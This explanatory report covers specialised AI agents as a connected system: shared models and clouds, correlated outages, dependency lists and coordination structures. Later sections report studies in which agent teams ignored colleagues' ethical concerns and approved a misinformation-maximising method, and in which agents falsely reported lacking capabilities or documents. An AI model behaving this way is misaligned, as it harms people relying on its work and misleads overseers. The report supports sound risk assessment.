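# Specialised AI consultants as an interacting system: coordination, the spread of shocks and correlated failure across sectors

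## What AI consultants are and how they can fail together

An AI consultant is an AI system specialised in one field that an organisation relies on to give advice or act on it. A bank might use one to assess loans, and an electricity supplier might use one to buy tomorrow's power. Most run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude that also underlies many otherwise unrelated products. Some also exchange data and messages with other organisations' systems. Because of these shared models and exchanges, organisations that have little to do with each other can go wrong at the same time. An assessor has to judge how likely that is and how far the damage would spread.

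### The loop, and what the organisation hands over

Most AI consultants are AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework written by the research organisation Gradient Institute and funded by the Australian government. It defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats these steps. A system without this loop is not an agent under this definition, however good its single answer is.

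The electricity supplier's consultant, for example, has to buy power for tomorrow. It first plans to estimate demand and then compare offers. Its first action is to call a weather service, and the observation is a forecast of four degrees. On the next pass, it raises its demand estimate because the evening will be cold, then makes another call to fetch prices. A few passes later, it places an order. If the forecast was wrong, the error carries through every later step, because each plan starts from the last observation.

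Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and it can include any requirement for human approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. Two companies can therefore rent the same model and still have rather different consultants, so a shared model is reason to suspect that the consultants will err together but does not prove it.

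How much harm an error does depends on whether the consultant advises or acts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. The index surveys 30 widely used agents and grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. On that scale, "consultant" is a role for the human user. Sometimes only a setting separates advising from acting. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires human approval of actions by default, but agents triggered by a change in the data can run in the background without approval.

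Having a person review an AI consultant's advice does not guarantee much protection. Agents can produce decisions faster than reviewers can check them, and if a reviewer approves everything, the consultant is in effect acting on its own, even though it is still configured only to advise.

### Narrow services on general models

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, suggest calling a system specialised if it offers external users a small number of well-specified services, however it works internally. By this definition, a claims-handling product can be specialised even if the model inside it is capable of unrelated tasks. They admit that the definition is not fully rigorous, but it fits the market and explains why someone would want a specialised system. A buyer can write down what a claims assessor should do and check the product against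 that description, which is much harder for a system that will attempt anything.

The best technical argument for pooling data is Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. Given three or more separate datasets, some method that learns from all of them together will have an expected squared error no higher than that of methods trained on each one alone, and sometimes lower. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling takes more computing and gives a malicious contributor a way to bias everything at once. Industry has mostly chosen pooling anyway, and sells narrow products built on general models.

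Three examples from 2026 show the range:

- In September Google Cloud launched a version of Gemini Enterprise for financial services. Beinsure's *Google Cloud launches Gemini Enterprise for insurance and financial services* (2026) lists more than 50 finance skills, 13 data connectors and plans for deployment at Deutsche Bank.
- In June the chief executive of Cytora, an insurance-technology firm, claimed that its deployment at Zurich Insurance proves agentic AI has left the experimental stage, as O’Hanlon (2026), in *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*, reported. A supplier would say that, and one deployment is thin proof.
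- The Australian telecoms company Telstra has a trial, which Reid and colleagues describe, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications onto healthy hardware. This one acts.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they documented rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They warn that this creates potential single points of failure if a provider has an outage, changes its prices or releases a model version that is less safe than the last. Their index excludes agents confined to one domain and stops at the end of 2025, so it does not directly measure which models specialised consultants use. The pattern probably holds for them too, because leading models are so expensive to train, but an assessor should check each supplier. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among model providers, so a product's name may not be enough to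 identify the model behind it.

### From services to multi-agent risk

The idea of AI as a collection of specialised services predates such products. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task (the standard example is language translation) and some services develop new ones. Drexler offered this as an alternative to a picture then common in research on advanced AI, in which one very capable agent pursues its own goals. In Drexler's scheme, agents are one class of product, and combinations of specialised providers handle complex jobs, with some providers only coordinating the others.

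Part of the appeal was safety, since a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to thorough testing before release. But *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which restates Drexler's view as a diagram, places the main safety concern in large collections of services. In its diagram, one service's output can be another's input, an arrangement that testing each service alone does not cover.

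Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a system can work as intended in isolation and still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market. They also identify seven risk factors that apply across all three types, including network effects and weak security.

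This scheme fits consultants imperfectly. If a bank's system and a freight company's system both misread the same kind of document, neither has failed to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some multi-agent risks depend on general incompetence or vulnerability rather than on objectives. The useful part of their report here is the discussion of network effects, which treats the spread of errors separately from the correlated failures of similar systems.

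### Contagion and common cause

A shock is an event, such as an outage, a false report or a bad update, that impairs one or more parts of a system. It can bring down several organisations in two ways.

Contagion is the spread of a failure from one agent or organisation to another through a link between them. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it in a small experiment. They took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This happened without any attack, because each rewrite used the previous one as its source and nothing was checked against the original. The models are old and a request for humour invites distortion, so the figures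 should not be applied to a claims pipeline in 2026, but the mechanism applies to any chain in which each step uses the previous step's output without checking it.

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event makes several agents fail together without any message passing between them. Suppose a supplier ships an update that makes its model misread decimal commas. On the same morning, lending, claims and routing consultants at a dozen firms get European invoices wrong by a factor of a hundred. Insurers call this kind of exposure accumulation risk, which PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) explains as one shared model or event producing simultaneous losses. Reid and colleagues make a similar point that many running copies of one agent can repeat a flaw identically, which employees who think independently would not do.

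An assessor can distinguish the two routes by asking whether the second failure would still have happened if every link between the organisations had been cut. If so, the failures had a common cause. Correlated failure means that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The error correlation, ρ, measures this for any two agents. Because both routes produce correlated failure, an assessor cannot tell which one was at work from a count of simultaneous failures.

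In practice the routes also reinforce each other. An agent that receives a bad input from another agent may correct it, but Reid and colleagues note that it is less likely to do so if both run on the same model and share its blind spots. Their framework classes some common-cause failures as "propagation and contagion", including cases where several agents agree on a wrong answer because they share a model, which can happen without any communication between them.

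Of the two routes, dependence on the same few models is already a fact, but contagion from one company's agent to another's is still mostly a possibility. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design.

### When joint failure becomes systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one member, stops working properly. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it more broadly for systems that combine people and technology, to include significant impairment of a large part of the system and serious damage to social values, assets or goods. This definition would cover the slow polarisation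 of a society through social media. The narrower definition is easier to use when assessing AI consultants, because an assessor can at least tell when payments or deliveries have stopped.

Darius and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the domain, and they compare electricity and gas networks to show why. A coordinated virus attack on power stations and smart meters could cause a blackout almost at once, whereas the same attack on the devices in a gas network would leave gas in the pipes. The risk therefore depends on how long a service can run without the part that failed, and a list of AI systems does not include that information.

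Correlated failure and systemic risk can therefore each occur without the other. Forty consultants that all misspell a street name would do little harm, while one consultant that fails alone at a grid operator might do a great deal.

### Who governs the links

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

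Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline, and can see the whole system and change any part of it. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. Each still governs its own agents, but the others may have different incentives, and it may not be able to see how they work. Open environments have no central authority. Agents deal with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure and treat each other as untrusted by default. An organisation has fewer controls available under federated governance than under singular governance, and fewer still in open environments.

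It seems that an organisation can enter a tier without choosing to operate there, although the framework treats entry as a choice. Reid and colleagues themselves caution that a system built for human customers acquires an ungoverned agent as soon as one customer sends an agent instead. Insurers have already encountered this. In October 2026 the technology chief of Guardian Life, a US insurer, warned that outside agents were already contacting insurers, according to the headline of Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). By December some insurers were letting consumers' agents use their sales channels, subject to conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). Such conditions move the encounter some way from the open tier towards the federated one.

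Another limit of the tiers is that they classify interactions, so they miss failures that have a common cause but involve no interaction. Two firms whose agents never interact would each fall under singular governance, even if both depended on the same model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which followed a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, argues more broadly that current governance and risk management frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks.

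### Five organisations

In an invented example, five organisations each use one AI consultant. The consultants run on two foundation models, A and B, and four of the five run in the same cloud region (one provider's cluster of data centres in one part of the world).

| Organisation | What its consultant does | Model | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Assesses business loans | A | Shared |
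| Insurer | Assesses claims | A | Shared |
| Electricity supplier | Forecasts demand and buys power | B | Shared |
| Hospital group | Plans stocks of medicines and supplies | B | Separate |
| Freight company | Plans routes and deliveries | A | Shared |

A bad update to model A hits the bank, the insurer and the freight company, three firms in three sectors. A bad update to model B hits the electricity supplier and the hospital group. An outage of the shared region stops four consultants, but not the hospital group's. All of these are common causes. The hospital group and the freight company share neither a model nor a region, so none of these faults hits both.

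But the freight company delivers the hospital's medicines. If the update to model A sends lorries to the wrong depots, the hospital's consultant still works correctly but plans around stock that does not arrive. The shock reaches three firms through a common cause and then spreads to a fourth, the hospital, by contagion through the missed deliveries. No single organisation governs all five consultants, and none of the five organisations using them could draw up the table alone, because each knows at most its own row, and only if its supplier has disclosed the model and the region.

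## Listing what the consultants share

A dependency list records everything outside an organisation that its AI consultant needs in order to work. The table of five organisations covered two such things, the model and the cloud region, and a real list needs at least seven. It starts from a service that has to keep running, such as paying claims, because a supplier can be trivial for one service and indispensable for another. The assessor then works through five steps:

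1. Name each consultant the service relies on, and how long the service could run without it.
2. For each consultant, write down the supplier at every layer, with the version or location, the date and the evidence. A technical log is better evidence than a sales brochure.
3. Write "unknown" where nobody can answer. A blank cell looks like independence, so an unknown should count as shared until someone shows otherwise.
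4. Re-sort the list by supplier. Each line then shows which consultants would fail together.
5. For each supplier, consider two faults: it stops, or it keeps running and delivers something wrong. A second copy of a data feed helps with the first and is useless against the second.

### Seven layers

A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which a consultant fetches passages before it answers. An update channel is the route by which someone changes software that is already running.

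| Layer | What to ask | Who knows | What people usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model and version | Which exact version answers, and what takes over when it is unavailable? | The consultant's supplier | A fallback model, or a second model that checks the first |
| Cloud region | Where do the consultant, the model and the sign-in service each run? | The supplier's engineers and the cloud provider | Sign-in and control functions in another region |
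| Data and news feeds | Who first produced the data? | Whoever buys the data, and the feed's vendor | Two feeds that resell one source |
| Retrieval index | Which documents are in it, who can change them, and which model does the searching? | The team that built it | The search model, which otherwise different consultants may share |
| Software libraries | Which packages does the product contain, including those that other packages bring in? | The supplier's developers | Packages that nobody chose directly |
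| Update channel | Who can change the running system, and does the customer's delay cover every kind of change? | The supplier's release team and the customer's IT department | Settings, prompts and data files that skip the delay |
| Suppliers' suppliers | Whose failure would stop the supplier? | The supplier's purchasing and legal staff | Data-centre landlords, who may also be competitors |

The first line needs more detail than the model's name. Providers offer fixed versions of a model, and also names that always point to the newest release. Two firms that use the same newest-release name will change models on the same day without deciding to. A firm on a fixed version can choose when to change, until the provider retires that version.

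Libraries are hard to trace because they sit inside finished products that the organisation bought. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, and many organisations then spent weeks finding out whether their software contained it. A supplier can spare its customers that search by providing a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components.

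Most of the people in the third column work for somebody else. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) summarise a February 2026 meeting of banks, technology companies and academics, where members discussed how little firms can see of model design, performance changes and update schedules. Vendors often make changes at short notice. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports on a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carried out later that year. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

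Even if a supplier keeps a promise to be available 99.9% of the time, the buyer won't know whether its competitors would all lose service in the same nine hours of the year. Some models are also invisible to the buyer. Firms that answered the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) expected embedded or hidden models to be among the fastest-growing risks.

An assessor can partly check a supplier's answers by comparing the consultant's error log with the incidents that model providers publish. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's models returned elevated errors from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A consultant that failed at exactly those times, and during a few other Claude incidents, probably uses Claude somewhere, even if the supplier says otherwise. A single match is weak evidence,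 and a consultant that stayed up may still use Claude but have a working fallback.

### The five organisations again

Suppose the five organisations in the earlier example pool their answers and re-sort them by supplier. Alongside the two models and the shared region, they find a weather feed and a library that turns scanned documents into text.

| Shared item | Bank | Insurer | Electricity supplier | Hospital group | Freight company |
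|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Model B | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Shared cloud region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through sign-in | Yes |
| Weather feed | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Document library | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

An outage of the shared region would stop all five organisations from using their consultants. The hospital group had looked safe because its consultant runs elsewhere, but its staff sign in through a service in that region. If a new version of the library dropped the last row of every scanned table, the bank, the insurer and the hospital group would all lose figures, although they don't all use the same model. Members of the Bank of England's consortium likewise noted that failures can be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying models differ.

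The freight company, worried about model A, now hires a second routing consultant as a spare. Suppose model A is down 1% of the time, each consultant's own software is down another 1%, and these faults are independent. With one consultant, the company has no routing advice 1.99% of the time, or about 174 hours a year. Adding a spare that also runs on model A reduces this to 1.01%, or about 88 hours, nearly all of it caused by model A's outages. Adding a spare that runs on a different, equally reliable model instead reduces the total to 0.04%, or about three and a half hours.

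So the spare on model A protects the company from faults in the first consultant's software but not from faults in the model. Likewise, if the spare uses model B but runs in the shared cloud region, an outage there stops both consultants. A bad update is worse than an outage in one respect, because two consultants on model A may both send the lorries to the wrong depot, and a dispatcher who compares their answers will take the agreement as confirmation.

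The incident of 23 November was a small, real case of correlated failure. The errors affected Anthropic's models from the largest to the smallest, so a customer who used one Claude model as the backup for another had no dependable backup for those 78 minutes, although some requests did get through.

The list should also record who else would rely on the same backup. If every customer of model A plans to switch to model B, model B will have to serve all of them at once, and the backup contract may not reserve any capacity.

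### How concentrated supply is

The best current figures are for UK finance and come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and compute relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning very important to the business and its customers. The third-party share of highly material systems was 35% in 2024.

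That rise needs careful interpretation. Highly material systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems, although their number grew, and the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, as Wraight notes. A few large firms therefore strongly affect any percentage based on the number of systems.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The share for model providers was 18% in 2022. The newer cloud figure, 79%, counts relationships and includes compute, so the rise from 73% may not reflect growing concentration in the cloud. The regulators also caution that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison.

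The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, surveyed institutions worldwide about which AI models they use. In its report, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 69% of 615 institutions, including regulators, used OpenAI's models. Among financial firms alone, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), so the shares have probably changed since.

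Those three percentages add up to 168, which means that many firms use more than one provider. This doesn't necessarily give them a backup, because a firm that drafts emails with Gemini and screens payments with GPT still has only one provider for each task.

Counting each layer separately also understates the overlap. CCAF found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of financial firms, and some of these firms reach their model through the same cloud, GPT through Microsoft's or Claude through Amazon's. One outage can then cut off both a firm's cloud and its model. A count of relationships also gives a test account the same weight as the system that screens every payment.

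Regulators are poorly placed to fill the gaps. CCAF reports that only a fraction of them collect data on the third-party AI their firms depend on, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years. The four suppliers that the UK Treasury has designated as critical to finance, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all sell cloud services. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did conclude in November that AI is deepening interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

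All of these figures cover finance. An assessor looking at hospitals or freight should not use the percentages, though the same cloud and model companies also sell to those sectors.

### Outages as tests of the list

A past outage offers a cheap test: would the list, as it stood the day before, have shown who was about to fail?

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells software that runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a data file describing new kinds of attack. The file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had failed, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many by hand, which took some organisations days. Airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call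 centres all lost systems.

Many of these customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version or two behind the latest release, so that other customers would encounter any bugs first. The delay applied to new versions of the program but not to data files. A dependency list with the entry "CrowdStrike, one version behind" would have been accurate but falsely reassuring, so the update line has to cover every kind of change. For AI consultants, the equivalents are a supplier's edits to the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the retrieval index, any of which can alter the answers while the model version stays the same.

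The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 shows how a shared cloud provider can fail. It began in the Northern Virginia region, where two automated processes were updating the internet address records of a database service called DynamoDB. One process applied an old plan over a newer one, and a clean-up job then deleted the old plan, which left the record empty. Programs could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the record within about three hours, but its system for launching new servers relied on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog, so full recovery took about 15 hours.

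The outage in Virginia hit banks, payment apps, messaging services, games and government websites, including Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to access permissions, depend on the Virginia region. Customers had recorded where their own applications ran but overlooked where those functions ran. The hospital group in the example made the same mistake on a smaller scale with its sign-in service.

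On 3 September 2026, three AI providers had outages that began within two hours of each other. Anthropic reported errors from about 13:23 UTC and Grok's developer from 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI followed at about 14:43 with a routing error, which it fixed by 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude had recovered by 16:16, and some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours. Outages at one provider are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The outages affected the programming interfaces through which other companies' products use Claude and Grok, so any sector that had built on these models could have been affected.

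AI consultants from different developers can depend on the same data centre owner, which a customer could easily overlook. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the other companies affected (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies that rent computing from SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A firm that kept Grok as a spare for Claude may therefore have had both running in the same company's buildings.

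Nobody has confirmed that the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors, though the seven-minute gap and the lease make it plausible. OpenAI's failure came more than an hour later and has its own explanation, and CircleID points out that no shared upstream failure has come to light. The cause made little difference to customers that day, because failures that overlap leave them stranded even if the causes are separate. It matters a great deal for the list, because a shared landlord will produce the same pair of failures again and a coincidence probably won't.

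Two more outages in November 2026 affected systems outside the AI providers. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The next day, a router fault at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted radar data and aircraft communications, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. A consultant that takes instructions by email or plans deliveries by air depends on systems like these, so its list should include them.

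US officials attribute the recent outages to companies patching far more security flaws than before, now that AI models have found thousands of them. That doesn't easily explain a broken router, but the general worry is reasonable, because engineers with less time to prepare a patch make more mistakes. The discovery of so many flaws also makes a long delay on updates harder to defend, because a customer that waits a week avoids some bad patches but leaves known flaws open to attackers for that week. The update line should give the actual delay for security fixes separately from that for other updates, and name the person who can override each one.

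## Choosing how the consultants coordinate

A dependency list shows what the consultants rely on, but not their coordination structure, which is who passes work to whom and who checks the result. This structure affects how often a group of agents succeeds, how much it costs to run, and whether anyone catches errors before they reach a customer.

### Five structures

Suppose a bank wants to assess a business loan, which means reading the accounts, searching the news and valuing the collateral. It could arrange the work in five ways:

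- One agent does everything in order and writes the recommendation. Each step can use whatever the earlier steps found, but no other agent checks the work.
- Several agents work without seeing each other's results, and a final step combines their answers. That step can take a vote or an average, or simply paste the answers together.
- A central agent splits up the job, hands the parts to other agents, checks what comes back, asks for corrections and writes the recommendation.
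- Several agents work as peers. Each drafts an answer, reads the other drafts and revises its own. After a few rounds they settle on one answer.
- The bank's agent deals with an agent that works for the borrower. It asks for figures, and then the two negotiate the interest rate. Neither can see the other's files or instructions, and their interests differ.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first four structures, plus a hybrid in which a central agent's workers can also talk to each other. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tools, instructions and the total computation allowed stayed the same, so the agents in a team had to share the amount that a single agent had to itself. The table gives the average success rates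 for three of the structures.

| Tasks | One agent | Separate agents | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Peers did best on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). On average, using a team instead of one agent lowered the success rate by 0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than the decision to use a team.

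The logs show that financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on separately and planning in Minecraft does not, which explains the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the central agent then combined the findings. A single agent searched one source after another and covered too little ground. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages about both.

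Kim and colleagues derive from these results the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make performance worse if one agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But on office tasks, agents working as peers did better than a single agent, even though the single agent already had a 63% success rate. The full statistical model picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it could not reliably predict success rates on a new kind of task. Two of the six task sets also used only 20 tasks for each combination.

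Newer models pass the 45% mark on more tasks, so on this evidence the case for a team weakens as models improve, at least for work that stays equally hard. A bank should therefore test one agent on the bank's own loan files before paying for several.

### How far errors grew

Kim and colleagues also estimated from the logs how much extra work errors caused as agents passed them on, compared with one agent working alone. The factor was 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a central agent.

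Measured by failed tasks, errors grew only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, not 17.2. One agent alone failed about 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often. The final step in the separate-agents structure joined the agents' answers without comparing them, so an assessor should not apply the 17.2 figure to a group that votes. How much voting helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

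The ranking is still useful because it fits what the central agent did. It read each piece of work before using it, and the system forgot an earlier fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. This checking added turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a central agent and its workers needed 28, and the hybrid needed 44. The hybrid also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and duplicated work, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the central structure.

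### What goes wrong inside a team

A success rate doesn't tell an organisation what to repair. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 failure modes in three categories:

- System design covers faults in how someone set up the team, such as an agent that ignores the task's instructions.
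- Inter-agent misalignment covers faults between agents, such as not asking about an unclear request or disregarding another agent's input.
- Task verification covers faults in checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same figure for its own records, along with 32.3% for misalignment and 23.5% for verification, but the exact match suggests that it repeated the original figure. Fixing one workflow raised success by 9.4%, which supports the view that some failures come from the arrangement rather than the model.

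The failure rates come from models of the GPT-4o generation, so an assessor should not expect the same rates from a current system. The categories have dated less, but they are incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% were of types not covered by the 14 modes. The older scheme still describes coordination between agents in more detail, which is what matters here.

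Different coordination structures tend to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting cases. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, a correct minority view disappeared. When agents worked in a chain, the last one gave a confident probability although nobody had checked whether the evidence behind it had substance. When agents had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, but each failure leaves a trace to look for in a log.

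Splitting up work can also remove a constraint that a single agent would have respected. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consulting firm had to write a business proposal, and in the other two, a software team had to write a program. Each task set profit or efficiency against ethics. One task, proposing how a regional bank could raise its profit margins, was based on a real lender that had done so by discriminating among borrowers.

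With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that difference came from single agents refusing the task, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

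The transcripts show how this happened. A manager agent divided up the job, and the agent that projected revenue saw only a revenue problem. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that recommended as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the request anyway. A reviewer like this is worse than none if it leads the other agents, or the managers who bought the system, to assume somebody has checked the work.

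Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations and found that the shape of the team made little difference to the gap, while the choice of model made a large difference. With the later Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting tasks and a hospital treatment task but stayed the same size in a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only a few scenarios. A good result for the model alone doesn't reliably carry over to a team, so an organisation has to test the team it will actually run.

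### When the group grows

More agents also mean more talk. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team of n agents needs:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the budget is fixed, each agent soon has little left for its own work as the group grows, and the researchers put the practical limit at three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) per agent in groups of about eight. Token use doesn't measure quality, so the two results don't conflict, and neither gives the best group size for every job.

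Size can also change what a group decides. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered its last five rounds. Nobody told the agents to agree on one word as a group, but nearly all groups did.

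To simulate very large groups, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and then drew the choices from those records. They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words. In groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose with the size of the group:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
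|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A single trial with ten such agents would have had a 28% chance of showing the opposite of what a thousand would do. For some words, the group reversed its members' individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

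In this deliberately simple game, all the agents in a group use the same model, any two can meet, and neither word is correct. It is more like insurers' agents having to agree on one of two equally good codes for a type of claim than like a loan decision. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority's influence stayed steady or grew slightly with group size. Adding agents therefore does not protect a group that has started to agree on the wrong thing.

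### Messages between organisations

A protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to call tools and data sources, while agent-to-agent (A2A) protocols let an agent find another organisation's agent and send it work. These protocols define how a message is formatted and where it goes, but they don't ensure that its contents are true.

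Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation, with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had its own documents and passwords, and could reach the others only through a directory and a message relay. Four things went wrong that the protocol did nothing to prevent:

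- Agents often failed to ask. Whether they contacted a peer depended mostly on whether the task's wording mentioned that a peer held the document. One agent on a competition case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, when an agent it had never contacted held it.
- They believed what they heard. In no run did an agent go back to a source to test another's factual claim. One agent that could reach the web said it could not, and such a false report can stop a whole group from trying again.
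- Their records disagreed. Two agents could settle a fact in conversation and then file different versions of it.
- Limits changed on the way. When one agent passed a task to another, a price ceiling or a required approval could drop out or become looser.

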